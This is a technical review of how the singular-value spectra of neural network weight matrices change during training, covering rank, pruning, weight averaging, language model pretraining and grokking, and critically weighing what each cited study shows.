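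### Random bulk, outliers and heavy tails

In 2018, Martin and Mahoney arranged the spectra of trained weight matrices in a sequence. It starts with a bulk like that of a random matrix, continues with a few outliers beyond the bulk's edge, and ends with a heavy tail, in which the large singular values no longer separate clearly from the rest. They associated smaller batches with spectra later in the sequence and proposed that these spectra reflect stronger regularization by the training process itself.

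A later experiment showed that a network can fit its data without going through this sequence. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network in four ways from the same starting weights. The labels came from a known function that depends mainly on one input direction, plus some noise.

| Training method | Learning rate | Final spectrum | Test error |
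|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all data | 5.0 | Unchanged bulk | 0.364 |
| SGD | 0.1 | Unchanged bulk | 0.369 |
| SGD | 22.0 | Bulk with one outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail | 0.211 |

A linear approximation of the network around its starting weights had a test error of 0.319. The two networks with an unchanged bulk did worse than this, and the other two did better. With SGD, the outlier appeared only above a certain learning rate, and its direction then aligned with the direction in the target function.

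Wang and colleagues also proved that, with a sufficiently wide hidden layer and a small enough learning rate, gradient descent can fit the training data while the bulk of the singular values keeps its distribution. The total change in the weights is then negligible compared with their initial size. The theorem doesn't rule out individual outliers.

In these four runs, a heavier tail went with a lower test error, but Wang and colleagues found a counterexample in another network, which developed a heavy-tailed weight spectrum under SGD and still predicted worse than a constant equal to the average label. In a separate task that depended on five input directions, training with Adam produced both a heavy tail and good predictions, and the network's top 100 singular directions aligned closely with those five. The researchers could check this alignment only because they had chosen the target function.

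## Spectra observed across image, speech and language networks

Yunis and colleagues followed the spectrum from checkpoint to checkpoint in the four networks in which they measured alignment, and compared it with each network's performance. Yunis added tests in his 2026 thesis. Researchers can't check these networks' singular directions against a known answer, because nobody knows in advance what function a network should learn from ordinary photographs, speech or text.

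| Network | Task | Optimizer | Peak learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Classify small photographs | SGD with momentum | 0.1 | 128 |
| UNet | Generate handwritten digits | AdamW | 0.0003 | 128 |
| LSTM | Transcribe speech | AdamW | 0.0003 | 32 |
| Transformer | Predict Wikipedia text | AdamW | 0.0006 | 256 |

They took most of these settings from earlier papers and averaged each result over three random starts. At each checkpoint, they decomposed every weight matrix and computed its entropy-based effective rank, divided by the matrix's rank. They left out biases and normalization parameters, which are vectors rather than matrices.

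For some layers, researchers had to choose which matrix to analyze. A convolutional layer with 512 filters, each covering a 3-by-3 patch of 512 channels, becomes a 512-by-4,608 matrix when each filter is written out as one row. In the Transformer, Yunis and colleagues stacked the query, key and value weights of all heads in a layer into a single 2,304-by-768 matrix. The spectrum of this stacked matrix describes what the layer reads from the residual stream, but it does not give the rank of any head's QK matrix.

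### Unequal growth and falling rank

Yunis and colleagues plotted the singular values of one matrix from the middle layers of each network, and the largest grew much more than the rest. Some of this would happen even if training only scaled up the whole matrix, since doubling singular values of 4 and 1 adds 4 to the larger and 1 to the smaller. Scaling the whole matrix doesn't change its effective rank, so a change in effective rank is better evidence that the spectrum changes shape. Effective rank fell during training in nearly all matrices of all four networks, though by different amounts in different layers.

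In VGG-16, effective rank changed abruptly when the learning rate dropped tenfold, after epochs 82, 120 and 160 of 164. An abrupt spectral change between checkpoints may therefore result from the learning rate schedule rather than a new mechanism.

Yunis and colleagues chose established settings so that the trends would reflect common practice. But earlier researchers had already tuned these settings to work well, so the main runs include no networks that trained normally but generalized badly. Within each run, rank fell while performance improved, but the size of the weights and the learning rate also changed, and any of these could explain the improvement. We also can't use a correlation within runs to judge which of two networks is better. If effective rank falls from 500 to 400 in one network and from 400 to 300 in another while both improve, the network that ends at 300 won't necessarily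 perform better. Yunis and colleagues note that high-rank solutions might also generalize.

*Dynamic Rank Adjustment for Accurate and Efficient Neural Network Training* (2025) provides a counterexample to the general fall in rank, showing that a network can generalize without compressing most of its weight matrices. When ResNet-20, a network with residual connections, was trained on the same photographs that Yunis and colleagues used for VGG-16, only three layers showed a noticeable fall in rank, yet validation accuracy reached 92.23%. A version whose convolutional layers were restricted to half the full rank ended with low rank in most layers and was slightly less accurate, at 91.08%.

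### Top singular vectors settle first

In all four networks, the top singular vectors approached their final directions earlier than the others. In VGG-16, agreement with the final checkpoint also changed sharply midway through training, which Yunis and colleagues attribute to a cut in the learning rate. They suggest that the top directions stabilize because the top singular values grow very large while the gradients stay small.

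The wider spacing of the top singular values also explains part of this result, because small changes to a matrix easily rotate or reorder singular vectors whose singular values are close together. Low agreement further down the spectrum therefore doesn't show that the network is still learning there. Comparing whole subspaces by their principal angles would be a better test.

### Removing half of every spectrum

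To see which singular directions matter for performance, Yunis and colleagues took each checkpoint, removed half of the singular values from every matrix except the final layer, and measured the loss without further training. The training and validation losses stayed close to those of the full network when they removed the smaller half, but performance was much worse when they removed the larger half.

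Even before training, when the weights are random, the top half of a large square matrix's spectrum holds about 89% of the energy. For inputs spread evenly over all directions, removing the bottom half changes the output by about 33% of its length, whereas removing the top half changes it by about 95%. A larger effect from removing the top half is therefore weak evidence of learned structure. The small loss from removing the bottom half is more informative, because 33% errors in layer after layer could easily have ruined the network.

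The test also can't show that every small singular value is unimportant. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) describes a finer test on transformers, which removes a tenth of a matrix's singular values at a time and measures perplexity, a score that rises as a language model gets worse at predicting text. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most. But in the two matrices of each MLP block, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing a tenth from the middle of the spectrum.

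A direction with a singular value of 0.1 contributes as much to a layer's output as one with a singular value of 1 if the inputs are ten times larger along it. *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that singular vectors whose singular values fall outside the random band, at either end, overlap strongly with the main directions in which the activations vary. The weight spectrum alone doesn't show how large the inputs are along each direction.

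Yunis and colleagues did not prune the final layer because in some tasks its rank was so low that pruning it hurt performance anomalously. In language models, this layer is the unembedding, which turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) gives another reason to treat it separately. It cites measurements by Cancedda in which removing the 5% of input directions with the smallest gains from the final layer's residual stream raised the loss more than removing a random subspace of the same size.

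Yunis also tested the top directions by preventing a network from using them. He trained an MLP on pairs of images, either a handwritten 0 beside a car or a 1 beside a truck. Either image is enough to determine the label, but networks normally learn to use only the digit. After each round of training, he blocked updates along three more of each layer's top singular directions and trained again. The network began to use the photographs after the early rounds and later relied on them heavily. When he instead treated each matrix as one long list of numbers, ignoring its rows and columns, the network learned nothing new. This is good evidence that the top directions carried the digit features in this small network. In larger image classifiers, however, combining networks trained this way worked no better than combining networks trained independently from different random starts.

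### Stronger weight decay

Yunis and colleagues also retrained the networks with different amounts of weight decay and tracked their rank. They show results for coefficients of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 for the UNet, LSTM and Transformer, and of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for VGG-16. Stronger decay lowered the effective rank further, until all the weights collapsed towards zero. It also narrowed the gap between the full networks and those without the bottom half of their spectra, as one would expect if the weights had become lower-rank.

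The weights of VGG-16 collapsed at a smaller weight decay coefficient, and Yunis and colleagues suggest that its optimizer may be the reason. A rough calculation supports this. With AdamW, a coefficient of 10 shrinks the weights by 0.3% per step in the UNet and LSTM and by 0.6% in the Transformer. VGG-16 was trained using SGD with momentum, which updates the weights using a running sum of recent gradients. That sum usually includes the weight decay term, so a momentum of 0.9 makes the decay about ten times stronger in the long run. At a learning rate of 0.1, a coefficient of 0.01 therefore shrinks VGG-16's weights by about 1% per step, more than a coefficient of 10 does in the Transformer.

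Effective rank doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, so it can't detect a collapse in their size. Anyone who monitors rank should monitor size too.

Moderate weight decay sometimes gave better performance than none, and some networks trained with strong weight decay still generalized despite their much lower rank. Yunis concludes that, very roughly, lower rank is associated with better generalization and a smaller gap between training and validation loss, until the rank becomes too low for the task. He expects this limit to vary, since a language model may need many directions to memorize rare words, while a ten-class classifier may not.

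The sweeps are closer to a controlled experiment than the original runs because only the decay coefficient changes. But decay affects the size of the weights as well as their rank, so a benefit from decay may not come from lower rank. *Spectral Weight Decay* tested a form of decay designed to lower rank on a language model with 257 million parameters. It reduced the mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17, but validation loss rose by 1.10%. The increase is small given that the model becomes easier to compress, but it shows that lower rank doesn't improve predictions by itself.

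### Rank under true and random labels

Comparing networks trained on correct and random labels is a more direct test of whether rank indicates how well a network generalizes. In the four-layer MLP of Yunis and colleagues, the middle layers had a much lower effective rank with correct labels than with random ones after 300 passes through the photographs. Weight decay can't explain the difference because neither network was trained with it. They found similar differences in VGG-16, also trained without weight decay, and in the LSTM.

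Yunis and colleagues suggest that this difference reflects structure shared by photographs of the same class. A feature that helps the network recognize one truck will often help it recognize another. With random labels, that feature no longer predicts the label, so the network has to separate the photographs in other ways, which may require more directions.

*Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) reports the opposite order in the input layer of an MLP that classifies handwritten digits. Both trained networks fitted more than 99% of their training examples.

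| Input layer | Untrained | Correct labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | – | 98.3% | 9.9% |
| Normalized effective rank | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Share of values outside the random bulk | 0% | 6.4% | 76% |
| Tail exponent α | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

Effective rank fell in both networks, but further in the one that had only memorized. The spectra still differed when the networks had the same training loss, so the difference isn't only due to comparing them at different stages of training.

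The two studies examined different layers and different data, so both results can be correct. Memorization may lower the effective rank of the input weights in a network trained on digit images because pixels near the edge are almost always black, so the gradient hardly changes the weights attached to them. If memorizing requires the other weights to grow more, the spectrum becomes more uneven. Low effective rank can accompany generalization in one layer and memorization in another, so an observer using it as a data-free signal would need to know which values are normal for that layer and task.

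The timing of a measurement may also matter. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports that the effective rank of the training gradients, which requires data to compute, rises while a network memorizes incorrect labels and collapses after it has fitted them. A low value late in training can therefore follow a period of memorization.

### Pruned networks that can still learn

In 2018, Frankle and Carbin found that a network can contain a small subset of weights that trains to about the same performance as the whole. They called such subsets lottery tickets. To find one in a larger network, researchers train the network fully and note which weights are largest. They then return those weights to their values from early in training, fix the others at zero and train again.

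Yunis and colleagues kept the largest 5% of the weights in a trained VGG-16 and reset them to the values they had after the fourth pass through the data. For comparison, they kept a random set of weights with the same share in each layer. The largest weights preserved many more of the trained network's top singular vectors than the random ones did, although the deeper layers showed little agreement. During retraining, the top singular vectors of the network with the largest weights loosely followed their original course. Those of the network with random weights did not, and that network soon stopped improving. The results were similar for the LSTM when they kept 25% of its weights.

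Yunis and colleagues conclude that keeping the largest weights acts much like keeping the top singular directions. But their comparison with randomly selected weights matches only the number of weights kept, not their size. If the entries of a matrix were independent and normally distributed, the largest 5% would hold about 28% of the sum of squares, compared with 5% for a random selection. Keeping the largest weights therefore approximates the matrix better in general, and should also preserve the top singular vectors better. Comparing selections with equal sums of squares would show whether the singular vectors matter beyond this effect of weight size.

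### Averaging networks that share early training

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a poor network. But if two copies share the early part of training and then continue on differently ordered data, their average can perform well. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. To measure it, they move in a straight line from the weights W₁ of one copy to the weights W₂ of the other and compute the barrier:

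barrier = max over α of [ℓ((1 − α)W₁ + αW₂) − (1 − α)ℓ(W₁) − αℓ(W₂)]

where ℓ is the loss and α runs from 0 to 1. A barrier of zero means that the loss along the line is never higher than one would expect from the losses at its ends.

Yunis and colleagues split their networks at ten points, from the start of training to a few passes through the data, and trained each copy to the end. When the copies split late enough for the barrier between them to disappear, their final matrices shared a small number of top singular vectors. The rest of the first 100 vectors hardly matched. Copies from different random starts shared almost no top singular vectors and had a barrier between them, even when they split at the same time and then saw the data in the same order.

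Averaging may work because the networks share their top directions. Suppose two networks each have one strong direction with singular value 4. If they share it, the average keeps it at 4, but if their input and output directions are perpendicular, the average has two directions at 2. Averaging also weakens the small singular directions that the networks do not share, but the test with half the spectrum suggests that these matter less.

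The overlap between two networks' top singular vectors can be computed without data, and it might help predict whether averaging the networks' weights will work. A low overlap can be misleading, however, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its singular vectors but not its function. According to Yunis and colleagues, Ito and colleagues found in 2024 that methods for matching the units of two networks also match their top singular vectors.

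Yunis and colleagues also tested the link by adding random noise to nearly all the weights after the fourth pass through the data, then continuing training. The noise ranged from 10% to 250% of the size of the weights. With more noise, the final networks shared fewer top singular vectors and the barrier between them grew. Because the noise disturbed every direction at once, the experiment doesn't show that the top directions are responsible. A more direct test would add noise only to the top directions in some runs and only to the other directions in the rest.

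## Weight spectra during language model pretraining

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) tracks how the unembedding, a language model's final layer, changes during training. It uses two public series of checkpoints, one from EleutherAI's Pythia models and one from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models.

### How precisely checkpoints can date an event

Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, saved at initialization, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. All sizes train on the same data in the same order, so researchers can compare them at the same step. Yunis made this comparison and found that adjacent layers aligned much later in the largest model he examined.

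Pythia's learning rate stops rising at step 1,430, so researchers can't tell whether a change between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 came before or after that point. Other public series have no early checkpoints. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint is at step 5,000, and SmolLM3 has one only every 40,000 steps.

Uneven gaps between checkpoints also affect when a matrix seems to change most. He and colleagues subtracted the average row from Pythia's unembedding, took the subspace of its top ten input directions, and measured the principal angles between consecutive checkpoints. This subspace moved most between steps 128 and 256 in the models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters, and between steps 256 and 512 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In the two smaller models, it moved further in those 128 steps than in the next 256, so its net movement per step fell by more than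 half. However, the previous interval, from step 64 to step 128, is only half as long, so the subspace may have been moving just as fast then, which makes the peak weaker evidence of when the movement began than of when it slowed.

A single unusual checkpoint can also be mistaken for an event in training. He and colleagues estimated the 1-billion-parameter model's unembedding at step 113,000 by interpolating between neighbouring checkpoints, but recovered only 36% of its variance. They link this to an anomaly at step 116,000.

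### Early reorganization of the unembedding

The unembedding has one row per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the final vector in the residual stream. He et al. approximated every row at every checkpoint as a sum of a few directions from a shared dictionary. They combined six measures of how the dictionary changes, such as how far its directions rotate and how much they grow. In all three Pythia models, the changes were most concentrated between step 512 and about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In OLMo-2-7B, the peak came 1% to 3% of the way through the main training phase, but it was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

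This method needs only the weights. To learn what the rows represent, He and colleagues added labels from WordNet, a database that sorts words into categories such as animals. They trained simple classifiers to recognize 35 categories from the rows of the 160-million-parameter model. Median accuracy on unseen words rose from 50% at the start of pretraining to 87% at the end, and accuracy rose most between steps 128 and 1,000 for 33 of the categories. This approach can detect word categories forming without running text through the model, but it needs labels for the words.

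The unembedding also makes it harder to match changes in the weights to changes in behaviour. At step 512, a linear classifier could predict almost perfectly from the 6.9-billion-parameter model's residual stream whether a sentence had a singular or plural subject, but the model's accuracy in choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are" was still at chance. A change in the weights soon after step 512 could therefore come before the correct behaviour but after the residual stream contained the information needed for it.

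He and colleagues also tested whether how early the unembedding changes affects the final model. They trained models with 31 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and varied only the unembedding's learning rate. Each fourfold increase halved the median step at which dictionary directions reached their greatest length, from 128 to 64 to 32. The fastest-changing model had a much lower loss early in training, but the final losses differed by at most 0.06. The result suggests that an early change in the unembedding does not predict a better final model, though each setting had only one run.

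### Starting weights and stable rank

Part of a spectrum's trajectory depends on the size of the starting weights. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, drew the entries of each matrix with standard deviation

s = d^(−γ)

where d is the number of inputs. The standard choice is γ = 0.5. With 2,048 inputs, γ = 1 makes the starting weights about 45 times smaller.

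With standard weights, stable rank began high and declined slowly. With small weights, it also began high, but dropped steeply and then climbed. The theory of outlying singular values explains how the same learning can produce both curves. For example, a 2,048-by-2,048 random matrix has a stable rank of about 512 at either scale. With standard weights, the random bulk ends at 2 and hides an added learned direction of strength 1, so stable rank stays near 512. With small weights, the bulk ends at 0.04 and the random matrix has a total energy of only 1. Adding the same learned direction, which also has an energy of 1, lowers stable rank to about 2. If nine more directions reach the same strength, stable rank climbs to about 11.

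The gradual rise in rank is therefore visible in the weights themselves when they start small, whereas Boix-Adserà and colleagues could see it only by subtracting the initial checkpoint. Stable rank may fall in one model and rise in another because their weights started at different scales, rather than because the models learn differently.

Small starting weights also improved performance, but the gain depended on the model's size and architecture. Hang and colleagues found that, in the standard architecture, small starting weights lowered the validation loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. The gain returned in the larger model when the researchers used a smaller constant in the normalization layers and added an adjustable gate to each attention head's output. The average score on eight benchmarks was then 25.0% with small starting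 weights and 22.5% with standard ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 7.6% compared with 2.7%.

Hang and colleagues attribute the gains to learning simple structure first and richer structure later, as the stable-rank curve suggests. But the starting scale also changes how strongly each layer affects the residual stream, and they found that performance worsened when γ exceeded 1. Their experiments don't separate the effect of this change in layer strength from the effect of the rank trajectory.

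### Training on symbols before language

Another way to change the starting weights is to train the model on artificial data first. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254-million-parameter transformer on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data, replaced its input embedding and unembedding with random ones, and then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of web text. One version started with logical derivations, another with formal languages built from matching brackets, and another with algorithmic tasks such as sorting. A baseline started directly with web text.

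The stable rank of the attention and MLP matrices fell throughout the symbolic stage when the training data was logical derivations, but soon levelled off on the other two kinds of data. The models with symbolic training generally began language training with a lower stable rank in their attention matrices than the baseline. In all four models, the stable rank of these matrices then dropped sharply before levelling off.

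| Symbolic training | Perplexity on web text | Mean accuracy on 17 tasks | Relative loss of accuracy after removing 40% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% | 24.7% |
| Algorithmic tasks | 11.088 | 76.8% | 31.6% |
| Bracket languages | 11.074 | 80.3% | 22.0% |
| Logical derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% | 14.4% |

The model that had learned logic was the most accurate and lost the least accuracy when Cheng and colleagues removed weights. But a low starting rank can't be enough to produce either advantage. The algorithmic data also tended to lower the starting rank, yet the model trained on that data was no more accurate than the baseline and lost the most accuracy when weights were removed. The comparison is also limited because each condition had only one full run, and because the 17 tasks were those on which at least one model with symbolic training reached 80% accuracy, which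 may favour these models over the baseline.

### Weights and activations can move in opposite directions

Spectral measures of activations, which require data, can behave quite differently from the same measures on weights. In 2025, Melody Li and colleagues divided the changes in language models' activation spectra during pretraining into three phases: a warm-up phase; an entropy-seeking phase, in which the variance spreads over more directions; and a compression-seeking phase, in which it concentrates again.

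Cheng and colleagues observed the last two phases in their models. They ran 15,000 text samples through each checkpoint and computed an effective rank from the squared singular values of the activations. Early in language training, the effective rank rose while the stable rank of the attention weights fell sharply. Later, the activations became more concentrated while the stable rank of the weights levelled off.

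The two can diverge because activations depend on a matrix's inputs as well as its weights. Suppose a matrix has singular values 4 and 1. If its inputs vary equally along both input directions, the outputs have variances 16 and 1, and an effective rank of 1.25 by the squared formula. If the input variance along the weaker direction then grows 16-fold, both output variances become 16 and the effective rank rises to 2, even though the weights haven't changed. A phase in the activations therefore doesn't imply a matching phase in the weight spectrum, and someone who looks only at the weights could miss it.

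### Effective rank and performance

Some researchers have proposed that a low effective rank in the unembedding harms language models. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* by training 108 models with the OLMo design. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings and were trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens. The researchers varied the batch size, weight decay and learning rate, and measured the unembedding's effective rank as a percentage of its maximum.

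Across all the models, a higher effective rank went with a lower loss (rank correlation −0.70), but model size and training settings affect both. After controlling for the settings, Kulkarni and colleagues report correlations of −0.13 and −0.26 in two analyses. Adding effective rank to model size, compute and number of tokens also did not improve predictions of the loss. Among the models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80%.

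Many models with high effective rank performed poorly, and these had typically been trained on only 8 or 32 billion tokens in large batches. Training on 8 billion tokens takes about 7,600 steps with 512 sequences per batch, compared with 122,000 steps with 32 sequences per batch. A random unembedding matrix of this shape has an effective rank above 99% of the maximum, so a high value may only mean that training has changed the matrix little.

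Stronger weight decay raised the effective rank of the unembedding, though it lowered it in most other matrices. A component shared by all rows may explain this. Adding the same vector to every row changes all token scores by the same amount, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The gradient therefore does not shrink such a component, but weight decay does. AdamW can build one up because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. In trained Pythia and OLMo models, He and colleagues found that the average row is nearly aligned with the unembedding's top input direction.

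Kulkarni and colleagues define effective rank without subtracting the average row, and the rows in their models point in similar directions. The last column below shows the effective rank that a shared component alone would produce if all rows had the same length and the remaining energy were equal in every other direction.

| Parameters | Width | Average cosine between rows | Measured effective rank | Expected from shared component |
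|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 64 | 0.91 | 49% | 55% |
| 28 million | 384 | 0.79 | 74% | 79% |
| 75 million | 768 | 0.66 | 85% | 88% |

By this rough calculation, most of the shortfall from 100% could come from a component that cannot affect the model's predictions. That would help explain why effective rank is so weakly related to the loss. Recomputing the effective rank after subtracting the average row would test this.

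Effective rank was more informative about the effects of quantization, which saves memory by rounding weights to fewer bits. Among the 4-million-parameter models, the loss after quantization rose almost steadily as effective rank fell. Some of these models had performed well before quantization despite a very low effective rank, so effective rank revealed a weakness that the loss before quantization did not. The relationship had exceptions at 28 million parameters and was inconsistent at 75 million. The models most damaged by quantization had also been trained with weak weight decay, which affects every matrix, so the unembedding's spectrum may not have caused the damage.

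Kulkarni and colleagues also examined why the smallest Pythia models get worse late in training, which earlier researchers had blamed on low rank. In Pythia-14M, the loss rose as the unembedding's effective rank dropped sharply. Neither change occurred in an OLMo model with matching settings, except that its attention and MLP blocks ran in sequence rather than in parallel. Another OLMo model of the same size, trained on 8 billion tokens in small batches, developed a much lower effective rank but did not get worse.

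Low rank is therefore not sufficient for late degradation, at least over a run of that length. Kulkarni and colleagues also conclude that it is not necessary, but these runs don't show this, because the only model that degraded also lost rank. Settling the question would require changing the rank directly while keeping the other settings fixed.

An unembedding's effective rank is therefore not a reliable way to tell which of two language models is better, especially if their training settings differ. Within a single run, a sudden drop like the one in Pythia-14M is a reason to check the loss, but a gradual decline may be harmless. These results come from one matrix in small models, so they don't show whether the spectra of particular attention heads are more informative.

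## Grokking: when the spectrum changes

Grokking allows a sharper test than language model pretraining because the network's behaviour changes at an identifiable step. Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition under four conditions, which varied the weight decay and the share of number pairs used for training. They tracked the effective rank of every weight matrix, as well as the alignment between the first attention matrix and the embedding, which turns each number into a vector.

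| Training pairs | Weight decay | Validation loss | Effective rank | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | Stays high for the whole run | Stays high | Does not develop |
| 30% | 1.0 | Drops suddenly, long after memorization | Drops at the same time | Starts early in the middle directions and moves to the top |
| 70% | 0 | Falls gradually | Falls | Develops in the top directions |
| 90% | 0 | Falls together with effective rank | Falls from the beginning of training | Develops in the top directions |

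All three networks that generalized ended with a lower effective rank than the one that did not. The run on 90% of the pairs shows that, with enough data, a network can reach low rank and generalize without weight decay. Many of that network's singular values exceeded 1, which Yunis and colleagues think complicates the view that generalization depends on small weights.

The run on 70% of the pairs is harder to compare with the others because it used the settings with which Thilak and colleagues had found a form of grokking without weight decay. Its generalization looked much less sudden when Yunis and colleagues plotted it with a linear axis for training steps. Many plots of grokking use a logarithmic axis, which gives steps 10,000 to 20,000 the same width as steps 100 to 200 and so makes a late, slow change look abrupt.

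### Why the solution to modular addition has low rank

Part of the link between low rank and generalization comes from the task itself. The trained network computes cosines of a + b, and it can do so with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), with w = 2πk/p

where p is the modulus and the whole number k is a frequency. For each frequency, the network needs only the cosine and sine of wa and wb. The embedding can therefore place all p numbers on a circle, which takes two directions. A solution with three frequencies needs six directions, however large p is.

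In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) measured the frequencies in a 113-by-128 embedding for addition modulo 113. In the grokked network, three frequencies held 89% of the embedding's energy, compared with 28% before grokking. An even spread over all frequencies would put 5% in any three.

Even so, effective rank can stay fairly high. Suppose each frequency divides its energy equally between two perpendicular directions, and the other 11% is spread evenly over the remaining 107 directions. The stable rank is then 4.6, but the effective rank is about 65, compared with over 90 for a random matrix of this shape. The many weak directions keep the effective rank high even though they hold little energy.

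Yunis and colleagues acknowledge that their low-rank result follows directly from the Fourier solution that Nanda and colleagues had found. They argue that effective rank is useful because one can compute it without knowing what solution to look for.

### Alignment that starts in the middle of the spectrum

In the run that grokked, the alignment began early in training among singular vectors in the middle of the ranking, then gradually moved to the top. Yunis and colleagues could see this because they plotted the first 100 diagonal entries of the overlap table, whereas an average over the top ten would not have shown the early alignment.

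Weight decay is a plausible explanation. As decay shrinks the random directions, a direction that the gradient maintains rises in the ranking even if its strength stays constant. The solution could therefore grow in the weights for some time before it dominates the spectrum.

This alignment might therefore be an early sign of grokking. It did not develop in the run that used 30% of the pairs and no weight decay, but the lack of weight decay alone could explain that.

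### Query matrices in two other tasks

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) looked for spectral changes in transformers trained on two tasks that do not involve modular arithmetic. In the Dyck task, a two-layer transformer reads a string of 24 brackets and predicts the nesting depth at each position. The training set has only 50 strings. In SCAN, a larger transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and the training set has 2,048 examples. For each task, Xu trained three networks with a weight decay coefficient of 1.0 and three without weight decay. All six networks with weight decay grokked, and none of the others did.

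Xu tracked the singular values of one query matrix per network, with all heads of a layer combined. On Dyck, the three largest values started at about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. In one network with weight decay, the largest was still about 1.24 at step 20,000, but the second had fallen below 0.001, so the matrix had almost exactly rank 1. A rank-1 query matrix limits every head's QK matrix to rank 1, so the compression restricts what the heads can compute and doesn't just change how the query and key matrices divide the gains between them.

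On SCAN, the gap between the first and second singular values grew from 0.03 to between 0.19 and 0.62. Without weight decay, the gap never exceeded 0.14 on Dyck or 0.033 on SCAN. The learning rate on SCAN was a tenth of that on Dyck, which also made weight decay ten times slower per step. This may explain the weaker compression on SCAN.

### Does the gap open before or after grokking?

Xu concludes from these runs that the gap is a consequence of grokking, because it was small at the grokking step and kept growing long afterwards under continued weight decay. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) reports the same seeds and grokking steps but treats grokking as an event in which the gap opens. Both papers use the same matrix and define the grokking step as the first step at which test accuracy reaches 95%, so their disagreement is about interpretation.

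The table gives the ratio of the two largest singular values at that step and at the end of training. It also gives a later grokking time for the same seeds and learning rates, based on a stricter rule that accuracy must reach 98% in three consecutive evaluations.

| Task and seed | First step at 95% | Step by the 98% rule | σ₁/σ₂ at the 95% step | σ₁/σ₂ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 600 | 2,900 | 1.13 | 3,187 |
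| Dyck, 137 | 1,400 | 4,400 | 1.19 | 2,841 |
| Dyck, 2024 | 1,000 | 7,500 | 1.09 | 1,756 |
| SCAN, 42 | 3,000 | 6,500 | 1.05 | 12.4 |
| SCAN, 137 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 1.11 | 8.7 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 2,500 | 7,200 | 1.02 | 6.3 |

With the 95% threshold, most of the gap clearly opened after grokking, so a large gap could not have caused the first rise in accuracy. The stricter rule places grokking 2,300 to 6,500 steps later, which could change the order of the two events. The timing is also imprecise because Xu saved these weights only every 200 to 500 steps. When Xu retrained one SCAN network with more frequent checkpoints, its grokking step moved from 2,500 to 3,000.

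In modular addition, the order was reversed. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, saved the attention matrices every 100 steps and counted a network as having grokked when its accuracy reached 90%. In the example Xu describes in detail, the two largest singular values were nearly equal at step 1,700, one was dominant by step 2,800, and the network grokked at step 3,100. The lead is only three checkpoints, and accuracy may already have been rising at step 2,800.

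The speed of weight decay may explain why the tasks differ. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, decay alone shrinks the initial random weights to about e^(−ηλt) of their original size after t steps.

| Task | ηλ | Grokking step | Initial weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.001 | 3,100 | 5% |
| Dyck | 0.001 | 600–1,400 | 55–25% |
| SCAN | 0.0001 | 2,500–4,000 | 78–67% |

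When accuracy reached 95%, much of the random bulk remained on Dyck and SCAN, but almost none remained on modular addition. A random bulk can hide a learned direction that the network already uses, so the step at which the gap opens may depend more on how fast weight decay removes the initial weights than on when the network learns. One could test this by subtracting what is left of the initial weights, e^(−ηλt)W(0), from each checkpoint and looking for the gap again.

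### Other proposed early signs

Xu also reports a gap that shrinks as the networks grok, but in a different matrix. Each row of this matrix is the change in all attention weights between two consecutive checkpoints, and there are three rows for Dyck and five for SCAN. By the time of grokking, the gap between the second and third squared singular values had shrunk by an average of 33-fold on Dyck and 43-fold on SCAN.

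This gap depends on the size of the updates as well as their directions. If every update became 5.7 times smaller, the gap would shrink 33-fold even though the spectrum kept the same shape. The gap also shrank in the networks without decay, though more gradually. A ratio of singular values would be a better test of whether the updates had concentrated in one direction.

Another of Xu's measures, the size of W_Q W_K − W_K W_Q, uses a single checkpoint. It is zero if the query and key matrices give the same product in either order. Xu found that it peaked, or paused in its decline, at or before the grokking step in all six networks that grokked. But this happened at step 600 in all three Dyck networks, which grokked between steps 600 and 1,400, and at step 1,500 in all three SCAN networks, which grokked between steps 2,500 and 4,000. The timing therefore did not indicate which of the three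 networks on each task would grok first.

Much of the decline in this measure probably comes from shrinking weights. By step 600 on Dyck, weight decay alone would reduce the weights to 55% of their initial size, and a product of two weight matrices to 30%. When Xu computed the measure for individual heads, it had fallen from about 1.0 to between 0.32 and 0.35. The measure also depends on more than a head's behaviour, because rotating the head's queries and keys together can change it without changing any attention score.

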